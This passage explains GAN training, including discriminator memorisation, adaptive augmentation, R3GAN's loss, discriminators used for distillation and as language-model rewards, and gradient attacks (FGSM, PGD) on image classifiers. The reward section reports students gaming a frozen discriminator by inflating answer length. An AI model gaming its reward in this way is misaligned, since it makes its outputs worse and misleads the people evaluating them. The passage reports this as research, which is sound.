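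But the same argument shows that the discriminator can miss a loss of variety. Suppose a generator memorises a sample of that size and outputs only those images, each equally often. No discriminator of the given design can reliably distinguish its output from the full distribution, even though the distribution may contain far more images. More training data would not reveal the problem, because the limit comes from the discriminator. For a discriminator with 20 million weights, though, the memorised sample would have to contain at least tens of millions of images, so the theorem doesn't explain why some generators make only a handful.

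A larger discriminator can detect more differences between real and generated data, but it also needs more data. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that a GAN generalises if its set of possible discriminators is small enough, whatever the size of the generator. If the set is too small, however, it may contain no discriminator that can tell certain different distributions apart.

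To look for missing variety in practice, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Similarly, a generator with N equally likely outputs will probably repeat itself within about √N samples. The test has three steps:

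1. Generate *s* images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the closest pairs, for example the top 20.
3. Check those pairs by eye for duplicates.

If batches of *s* images often contain duplicates, the generator probably has about *s*² distinct outputs. Frequent duplicates among 400 images would suggest about 160,000 distinct outputs. The estimate can be far too low if one image is very common, because a generator that makes the same image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, however varied the rest of its output is. Arora and Zhang point out that such an imbalance would itself be a failure of training.

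### When the discriminator memorises a small dataset

A discriminator can also become too accurate by memorising the real images. Its scores then depend on whether an image was in the training set, so the generator learns little from them about how to make new images look real.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, measured this by training StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN, on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. They scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images inside a trained image classifier; lower is better. Training began the same way for every subset, but the FID eventually started to rise, and it did so earlier with less data. Meanwhile, the discriminator's scores for real and fake images drifted apart. It also began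 to give real images outside its training set scores closer to those of fakes, a clear sign of memorisation.

The standard remedy for memorisation is to augment the training images by randomly rotating, shifting or recolouring them. In a GAN, however, the generator may learn to produce rotated or recoloured images. Karras and colleagues avoided this by applying the same kinds of random change to every image the discriminator receives, real or fake, including during the generator's updates. The generator's images then have to match the real ones after both have been augmented.

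This leads to clean images only if the augmented images still reveal what the originals were like. Suppose the program turns every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. All four orientations are then equally common, so the generator can't learn which way up a face should be. If the program applies this random turn to only 80% of images, 40% end up upright and 20% in each of the other orientations. The generator can match those proportions only by making upright faces. In the experiments, augmentations rarely affected the generated images when the program applied each one less than about 80% of the time.

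The best augmentation strength depended on the amount of data. Strong augmentation helped with 2,000 images, but every kind of augmentation was harmful with 140,000 (the full set plus mirror images). Karras and colleagues therefore made the strength adaptive, in a method called adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA). It starts with no augmentation and regularly checks what share of real training images receive a positive score, meaning that the discriminator considers them real. A share above 80% is a sign that the discriminator may be memorising the images, so the program augments more often to make its task harder. If the share is below 80%, the program augments less often.

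According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022), ADA reduced StyleGAN2's FID from 100.16 to 21.29 with 1,000 FFHQ faces, and from 49.68 to 10.96 with 5,000. Karras and colleagues also tested ADA on five smaller datasets. The table includes the kernel inception distance (KID), which is similar to FID but more reliable for small datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA | KID × 1,000 without ADA | KID × 1,000 with ADA |
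|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.48 | 3.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

The three animal datasets are of similar size, but ADA helped much more with dogs than with wild animals, so its benefit depends on more than the number of images. Even CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, was small enough for memorisation to matter. ADA cut the FID on that dataset from 6.96 to 3.49, and further tuning brought it to 2.42, compared with a previous record of 5.59.

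FID has a serious weakness on small datasets because it may not show whether a GAN has learned to make new images. With 1,000 faces, ADA matched the score of a hypothetical generator that only copies its training images. With 2,000 images, ADA ended up augmenting almost all the time, beyond the safe level, and the FID got worse again. A smaller discriminator did not prevent memorisation and generally made the images worse, although the theory of generalisation might suggest using one.

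### A simpler GAN in 2025

By the early 2020s, leading GANs relied on a long list of special techniques. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argued that a better loss makes most of them unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, combines R₁ and R₂ with a relativistic pairing loss, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced in 2018. Instead of scoring each image separately, this loss compares a real image *x* with a fake G(z):

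- the discriminator minimises log(1 + exp(−[D(x) − D(G(z))])) plus both penalties;
- the generator minimises log(1 + exp(−[D(G(z)) − D(x)])).

Under the ordinary loss, a single boundary may separate all the real images from all the fakes. The generator can then lower its loss by moving every fake just across the boundary, even if they all end up in the same place. The pairing loss compares each fake with a particular real image, so the boundary has to follow the real images more closely, and crossing it at one point is no longer enough. Earlier theoretical work showed that the ordinary loss has exponentially many false minima of this kind and that the pairing loss has none. But Huang and colleagues proved that training with the pairing loss does not always converge without a penalty.

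They tested each part of the loss on Stacked MNIST with a small network.

| Loss | Combinations found (of 1,000) | KL divergence from the true proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing loss with R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary loss with R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Pairing loss with R₁ only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary loss with R₁ only | Training diverged | – |

The penalties prevented divergence and the pairing loss restored variety, so neither could replace the other. The convergence proof for R₁ applies only near the equilibrium, so it is consistent with the failure of R₁ alone. Early in training, the fakes are far from the real images, so a penalty on the real images does little to limit the discriminator's slope at the fakes. That slope grew out of control in the runs that diverged.

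Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2 step by step, with a short training run on 256-pixel FFHQ faces after each change. The original had an FID of 7.52, which rose to 12.46 when they removed its special techniques. The new loss reduced it to 11.65, and a more modern network design accounted for most of the improvement, reducing it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the new loss with making training stable enough to change the design, but in this sequence they did not test the new design with the old loss.

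After full training, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75 on the 256-pixel faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It reached 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on 64-pixel ImageNet. A strong diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many steps, scored 2.23 on the same ImageNet test and ran its network 79 times per image, while R3GAN ran once. Some GANs scored lower still, including StyleGAN-XL with 1.52, but their discriminators use a classifier already trained on ImageNet. FID also relies on such a classifier, which gives these GANs an advantage in FID that people do not notice in the images.

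R3GAN's images were more varied than those of earlier GANs and nearly as varied as those of diffusion models. Its recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the generator covers, was 0.59 on the 64-pixel ImageNet images, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

Other researchers soon adopted the loss, and much of their work has gone into reducing the computation it requires. Calculating the penalties exactly normally requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute in large networks. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) instead adds a little noise to an image and penalises the resulting change in its score. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses a similar approximation, along with a small penalty that keeps scores from drifting, since the pairing loss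 depends only on the difference between two scores. *AgentGarten* (2026) uses the loss to train a video model and freezes most of the discriminator, which makes an exact penalty practical.

The loss does not help everywhere. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series. Some newer methods may not need gradient penalties. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) describes a generator that learns to transform noise into data through very small changes. Because each change is small, the real and generated distributions should overlap more at each step. The generator trained properly without a gradient penalty or augmentation of the discriminator's inputs.

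## Discriminators and generators used to train other models

Researchers also use discriminators outside ordinary GANs to improve models that can already produce images, video or text. The discriminator supplies a loss for qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a picture looks like a photograph. In robustness training, a generator can replace PGD and produce the altered inputs used to train a classifier.

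### Generating images in one step

Diffusion models are slow because they run a large network many times for each image. To save time, researchers train a copy, the student, to produce an image in one to four steps. The student's images tend to be blurry if it is trained only to minimise their squared error from the original model's, because it can't reproduce every image exactly and a blurred average keeps the error low. Real images are sharp, so a discriminator soon learns to detect the blur.

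*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) trained a student model with two losses. One came from a discriminator that compared the student's images with real ones, and the other pulled the student towards a frozen diffusion model, the teacher. With four steps, the student outperformed SDXL, a widely used model that took 50. The released version, SDXL-Turbo, built its discriminator on a separate image-recognition network. According to *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), this made high-resolution training impractical and is probably why SDXL-Turbo stopped at 512 pixels.

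Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, dropped the teacher's loss and trained against real images and videos alone. Their method has three stages:

1. They train a one-step student to match the original diffusion model under squared error. Its images are blurry, but adversarial training collapses without this stage.
2. They make a discriminator from a second copy of the diffusion model, adding layers that turn its internal features into a single score. Each network has 8 billion weights.
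3. They alternate discriminator and generator updates, using the non-saturating loss and an approximate R₁ penalty. Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss fell to zero and the generator produced only coloured plates.

The last stage took only 350 generator updates on images and then 300 on video. The trained model could generate a two-second clip at 1280 × 720 pixels in two seconds on one H100 chip, not counting decoding time.

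Raters compared the one-step model with the original running 25 steps. The score is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the one-step model minus the share in which they preferred the original. For images, the score was +37.2% on visual fidelity (detail, colour and realism), −13.1% on the structure of objects and bodies, and −8.1% on how well the image matched the text prompt. Seven other one-step models all scored below their own originals on fidelity. For video, the scores were +10.4% on fidelity and −38.5% on structure.

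Part of the gain in fidelity came from correcting over-exposure in the original model's images. Diffusion models usually rely on guidance, which strengthens the link between image and prompt but often leaves images over-exposed. The discriminator compared the student's images with real photographs, which don't have this fault. Lin and colleagues say the loss of guidance partly explains why the student's images match their prompts less closely, and suspect that the structural errors arise because one pass through the network has too little capacity.

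Other methods give the discriminator the teacher's outputs as its "real" examples. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes OSV, a video method that starts with real videos and later switches to the teacher's. Lin and colleagues argue that using the teacher's outputs limits the student to the teacher's quality. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) gives the same reason for using real recordings to train a one-step audio model.

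### Training without an existing model

A one-step generator can also train against a discriminator from scratch, but *Adversarial Flow Models* identifies a further source of instability. The adversarial loss requires the generated images as a whole to match the data, but it doesn't determine which noise input should become which image. Many assignments satisfy the loss equally well, so the generator can keep drifting between them.

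The remedy is an extra loss, ‖G(z) − z‖²/n, where n is the number of values in the noise and in the output. It is lowest for the assignment that changes the noise least, and for Gaussian noise that assignment is unique. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, training diverged without this loss. But the loss also makes the output more like the noise, so its weight has to fall during training. After 100 passes through the data, a small model had an FID of 29.4 with a constant weight and 8.51 with a falling one.

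The largest standard model reached an FID of 2.38 in one step. AlphaFlow, the best non-adversarial one-step model in the comparison, scored 2.81 but needed only about half as much computation to train. Depth also mattered. A 112-layer generator running once scored 1.94, while a 28-layer model with the same number of weights scored 2.02 running four times, using the same computation per image. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' suspicion that one-step models lack capacity.

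*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* uses a discriminator to improve quality without reducing the number of steps. It takes models already trained to minimise squared error and trains them for ten more passes through the data. Two control models received ten more passes of ordinary training instead.

| Model | Original FID | After more ordinary training | After training with a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
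| SiT | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
| JiT | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |

The controls show that the improvement came from the new loss, not the extra training. These figures are for generation without guidance. With guidance, the best FID improved from 2.06 to 1.53 for SiT but only from 1.86 to 1.80 for JiT.

### Video that stands still

A discriminator can only correct faults that are visible in its input. *AAD-1* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a generator that makes video in short chunks, each in one step and without access to later frames. Such a model could stream video as a user interacts with it. The discriminator in an earlier paper, *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025), also had no access to later frames when it scored each frame.

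Li and colleagues compared four discriminators. Dynamic degree measures motion, and drift measures how far a 20-second video degrades, so lower drift is better.

| Frames available to the discriminator | What it scores | Dynamic degree | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and earlier | Each frame | 1.08 | – |
| Current and earlier | Whole video | 42.07 | 7.10 |
| All | Each frame | 39.04 | 4.38 |
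| All | Whole video | 39.29 | 4.02 |

With the first discriminator, the generator produced completely static video. A copy of the previous frame is perfectly realistic, so the generator could get a high score by repeating that frame. Scoring the whole video restored the motion, and giving the discriminator access to later frames reduced the drift.

Even with the best discriminator, adversarial training in the main experiment raised the consistency of the video's subject from 92.14 to 94.34 but lowered the dynamic degree from 50.30 to 41.46. Without an earlier stage that brought the generator close to a diffusion teacher, adversarial training was unstable and the images degraded badly.

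### A discriminator as a reward for language models

When the generator writes text, the discriminator's gradient can't pass directly into it. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a small change to its weights either leaves a choice unchanged or switches it to another token. The discriminator's score therefore serves as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this approach to train a small student model on the answers of GPT-5-Chat. The teacher was available only through its text, so the student could not learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each word. The usual method in this situation is fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers word by word. Chi and colleagues' method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD),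 begins with one pass of fine-tuning, during which the discriminator also starts to learn. It then repeats these steps:

1. The student writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output layer, gives each answer a score. The student's update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
3. The discriminator's update lowers the same pairing loss as in R3GAN, with the teacher's answer as the real example and the student's as the fake.

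GPT-4o graded the results against its own answers, where a score of 50 means equal quality. On prompts like those in training, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning alone and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning lowered the student's average from 49.5 to 49.1 and GAD raised it to 51.0.

Some of that advantage may come from length, since automatic judges can favour longer answers. On the first set of prompts, the GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher's and 319 for the fine-tuned student's. The discriminator therefore didn't make the student's answers match the teacher's in length.

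An outside replication found a less consistent advantage. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) trained two students with GAD and with fine-tuning, and used three models as judges. GAD's average lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

Chi and colleagues also fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 updates, the student was exploiting the reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of updates.

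Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, made this kind of failure easier to examine. Their discriminator received eight measurements of each answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, instead of the text. It learned which combinations distinguished 4,000 example answers written by GPT-5.1 from the student's answers. Its weights on length were positive, so longer answers generally received a higher reward.

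When the researchers froze the discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By then the discriminator rated the student's answers as more expert-like than the real expert answers in about 92% of comparisons. When the researchers kept updating the discriminator, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

The effect on quality depended on whether the measurements included length. The table shows how often a judge preferred each student to the untrained model, excluding ties. Fine-tuning alone scored 79.0%.

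| Measurements | Frozen discriminator | Updated discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Including length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Updating the discriminator therefore helped mainly by stopping the student from exploiting length. Someone who knows about a shortcut in advance can remove it from a short list of measurements, but a discriminator that reads whole answers, like the one in GAD, can pick up length and many other unlisted shortcuts.

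An updated discriminator can also lose the ability to detect mistakes that the student has stopped making, because they no longer appear in its training data. The student may then start making them again. Ma and colleagues therefore drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student still trained only on its new answers.

In their analysis, the ideal score for an answer is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, where p is the answer's probability under the teacher and q is its probability among the discriminator's student examples. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the opposite. If all the student examples come from the current student, A scores log 16, or about 2.77, more than B. If half of them come from recent versions of the student that gave each answer half the time, the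 gap shrinks to about 2.01. The reward still favours A but is less affected by the student's latest change.

The pool improved GAD's average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points across the two students and three judges. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times without the pool.

The student and discriminator also need to be well matched. Chi and colleagues found that a student with 3 billion weights scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with one of 7 billion. A larger student scored 49.0 when the discriminator's early training was skipped, slightly below its score with fine-tuning alone, because the discriminator's feedback was not informative enough.

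A discriminator that keeps learning can still reward wrong answers, because it rewards resemblance to the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its evaluator can also come to share errors as they adapt to each other, and recommends checking them against outside preferences. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator to tell human answers from the model's, but the discriminator's score affects the reward only if the model's answer has already passed a separate correctness check.

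### Generators that attack a classifier

PGD searches for a damaging change to each image separately. A generator can instead learn a general rule for making such changes. Lee and colleagues proposed an early version, Generative Adversarial Trainer, in 2017. Their generator network replaces the fixed rule that FGSM uses to turn an image's gradient into a change. The generator's updates raise the classifier's loss on the altered images, and the classifier's updates lower it.

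The generator's changes must also stay within the perturbation budget, epsilon. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), the generator's last layer uses the tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying this output by epsilon keeps every change within the budget. The paper gives variety as one reason for using generators, since multi-step gradient attacks tend to produce similar changes.

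A trained generator can produce a change in one pass, without PGD's repeated gradient calculations. But it uses the same weights for every image, so it may miss a damaging change that a separate search for each image would find. It can also fall behind as the classifier improves, so training again requires balancing two networks. A classifier may then learn to resist its generator but remain vulnerable to PGD.

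*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) adds the gradient attack to a GAN. The discriminator trains on the generator's fakes and on real images that the attack has altered to mislead it. After training, the discriminator also serves as a robust classifier. Training on the altered images discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply around real images, much as the R₁ penalty does, so it could also give the generator more useful gradients.

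Liu and Hsieh report that their classifier was more robust than one from the leading adversarial training method of the time. They also found that the GAN trained faster and produced better images than SN-GAN, a stabilised GAN, on 143 classes of ImageNet. Their system combines a generator and an attacker, so a comparison with PGD training alone doesn't show how much robustness the generator added.

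Generative Adversarial Trainer and Rob-GAN also predate AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness introduced in 2020, so their original results can't be compared directly with later ones. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) cites stronger attacks that defeated two related defences, MagNet and APE-GAN, which used generative models to clean altered images before classifying them. Those defences worked differently, so their failure is not evidence that Generative Adversarial Trainer and Rob-GAN would also fail.

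## How projected gradient descent finds a hard example

Projected gradient descent must raise a classifier's loss on an image while keeping the altered image within a permitted region around the original. The shape of that region determines how each step is computed.

### The permitted region

Write x for the original image, a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ for the change to it. A threat model states the limits on δ and what the attacker knows about the classifier. PGD needs the gradient, so it assumes that the attacker knows the weights. Two norms are common:

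- **Maximum norm:** the largest |δᵢ| may not exceed ε. Each pixel can move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the region is a box.
- **Euclidean norm:** √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) may not exceed ε. The region is a ball, and the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

In both cases the altered pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, as Zhao and colleagues specify.

The same ε can therefore allow changes of very different sizes. For an input with n values, the corners of the box are a Euclidean distance of ε√n from its centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, that distance is about 1.74.

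Real attackers don't have to stay within either limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such threat models "highly limited", but they argue that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### One full step

The fast gradient sign method makes its example with a single formula:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

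Here y is the correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L the loss. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and sign replaces each entry of this gradient with +1, −1 or 0.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by treating the loss as linear near x. A change δ then raises the loss by g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient. Under the maximum norm, each term is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε, even if its gradient is tiny. Under the Euclidean norm, the best change is ε · g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method.

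A classifier with two inputs and weights (2, −3) computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)), where y is the true label. For the input (0.5, 0.2) with the label +1, the score is 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (−0.803, 1.204), with signs (−1, +1). With a budget of 0.1, FGSM therefore moves the input to (0.4, 0.3). The score falls to −0.1, which makes the prediction wrong, and the loss rises to 0.744.

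No other change in the box raises the loss more. The score changes by 2δ₁ − 3δ₂, which can't go below −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, and the loss always rises as the score falls. One full step is also the best attack on any linear classifier of this kind. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε = 0.25 on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

A Euclidean budget of 0.1 is too small to change the prediction in the two-input example. The best change is about (−0.055, 0.083), which leaves the score at 0.039.

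### Several smaller steps

PGD replaces the full step with a series of smaller ones and recalculates the gradient before each. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. The program adds a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel. The result is the starting point, x₀.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss at the current point, xₜ.
3. It moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
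4. It projects the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point in the permitted region.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken T steps. PGD-20 takes 20.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

For the box, projection moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of the range. For the ball, projection shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε, and the step follows the rescaled gradient instead of its sign. The method raises the loss but is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

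The table shows PGD applied to the two-input classifier with steps of 0.04. The example starts at the original input instead of a random point to keep the numbers simple.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24) | (0.46, 0.24) | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28) | (0.42, 0.28) | 0.0 | 0.693 |
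| 3 | (0.38, 0.32) | (0.40, 0.30) | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| 4 | (0.36, 0.34) | (0.40, 0.30) | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The third step would bring the total change in each input to 0.12, so the projection cuts it back to 0.1. PGD ends at the same corner as FGSM, after three gradient calculations instead of one.

### Why one step is not enough for a curved loss

The signs of a neural network's gradient can change as the input changes, unlike those of a linear classifier. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ gives a loss of 1 + 4δ − 40δ², again with a budget of 0.1. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to δ = +0.1, where the loss is back to 1. The highest loss is 1.1, at δ = 0.05. A single PGD step of 0.04 would raise the loss to 1.096.

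Many networks consist of linear pieces, and the gradient at x describes only the piece that contains x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper argues that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. FGSM can still increase the loss a lot, since the loss may keep rising across several pieces, but a single step often misses points where the loss is even higher.

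Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, its accuracy was 32.7% against FGSM, 4.1% against seven PGD steps and 3.5% against twenty. They also plotted the loss along the path from the original image to each adversarial example. Close to the original, the loss sometimes rose faster along the FGSM path, but PGD always reached a higher loss near the edge of the box.

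### Restarting from 100,000 random points

A curved loss can have many local maxima, points from which every small permitted change lowers the loss. PGD may stop at one that is much lower than the highest. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They continued each run until the loss levelled off, and tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

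The runs typically ended at maxima about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the changes they made to the image were nearly at right angles to each other. Some changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Yet for any one image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point.

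Mądry and colleagues concluded that PGD is close to the best possible first-order adversary, meaning an attack that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attack would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system needs to resist only attackers with realistic computing power.

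The study supports the conjecture for the networks and images tested, but it can't rule out "isolated maxima". If only one starting point in 100,000 leads to a much higher loss, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 random starts will all miss it. If only one in a million does, the chance is 90%. An attack that doesn't simply follow the gradient may also find examples that PGD misses. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) describes one based on semidefinite programming, a different kind of optimisation, which succeeded on 30% of the inputs where PGD had failed.

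### More restarts

With several restarts, the attacker keeps the most damaging result, so another run can't weaken the attack, but how much it helps depends on the network. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found networks for which the final losses from different starting points are not close together. In 10,000 runs on single MNIST images, some images reached a loss of 2.3 only from a good starting point. At that loss, the correct class has a probability of 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes must be as likely or more likely.

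The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3. One network used ordinary adversarial training, and the other used logit squeezing, a penalty on large output scores.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01 | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2 | 92.7% | 39.0% |
| The same, from 10,000 starts | 88.0% | 5.0% |

Logit squeezing made the loss surface so uneven that most searches got stuck, but adversarial examples still existed. Restarts also lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by 4.7 points. Even when the final losses are similar, a small difference can determine whether the prediction changes.

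Restarts can strengthen the attack more than extra steps do. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. When the attack also used 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%, although that test used a subset of 1,000 images.

### More steps

PGD needs ε/α steps to get from the centre of the box to its edge, so a larger budget ε or a smaller step size α requires more steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't change the attack's result.

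*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much can depend on these settings. For one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, the reported accuracy under attack was 48%. Tripling the step size reduced it to 26%, taking 50 steps to 20%, and taking 250 steps to 10%. More steps made no difference, but running the attack three times on each image lowered the accuracy to 7%.

Extra steps eventually stop helping because the step size is fixed. In the one-pixel example, the first step of 0.04 reaches a loss of 1.096. The slope there is still positive, so the second step moves to 0.08, where the loss is only 1.064. The third step returns to 0.04, and the search alternates between the two points forever. Two steps therefore give an easier example than one. A program can avoid this by keeping the point with the highest loss instead of the last point, but it still won't reach the maximum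 at 0.05.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found such cycles in real networks, at the edge of the box. If the loss keeps rising towards a point outside the box, each step crosses the edge and the projection brings PGD back to it. PGD still moves along the edge only in whole steps, so it may keep overshooting the best point, first from one side and then from the other. Once it returns exactly to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps, because each step depends only on the current point.

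They tested twelve robust classifiers with up to 1,000 steps per image. Successful attacks needed a median of two or three steps, depending on the classifier. On one ImageNet classifier, half of the unsuccessful searches had started repeating within 82 steps. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same accuracy for all twelve classifiers and saved more than 90% of the steps for several of them. Searches on two CIFAR-100 classifiers rarely repeated, so stopping early saved less than 2% of the steps.

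*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) halves the step size of projected gradient descent (PGD) when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. This version of PGD is part of the AutoAttack test.

More steps also don't help if the gradient is zero. Multiplying the weights in the two-input example by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the score becomes 40 and the probability of the correct label is so close to 1 that a computer may round it to exactly 1. The calculated gradient is then zero and PGD never moves, although the full step from before would still change the prediction. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work.

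Another remedy is to maximize a different loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared losses using 100 steps of Croce and Hein's method. On one CIFAR-100 classifier, maximizing the usual cross-entropy loss left 44.06% of images correctly classified. That fell to 39.59% with a loss that is based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score and does not change when the scores are rescaled.

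### A larger budget

A larger region contains the smaller one, so the highest attainable loss can't fall when the budget grows, but it can rise sharply. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked two classifiers of clothing images, one trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Against a budget of 0.1, their average final losses differed by only 0.052, and their accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. Against 0.2, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 8.35% and the second's to 68.24%. The results at 0.1 had given little indication of this gap.

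PGD may also find a smaller share of the adversarial examples that exist. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared it with an exact solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The table shows the share of MNIST test images that each method showed a classifier could get wrong. Each row is a separate classifier, trained for the budget in that row by a method that does not use PGD.

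| Budget | PGD | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was close to the perturbation limit. The gap between PGD and the solver appeared with both training methods. On a network trained on PGD's own examples with a limit of 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for 9.03% of inputs and the solver found them for 9.74%.

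Raising the budget also becomes meaningless past a certain point. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

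## Training a classifier on worst-case examples

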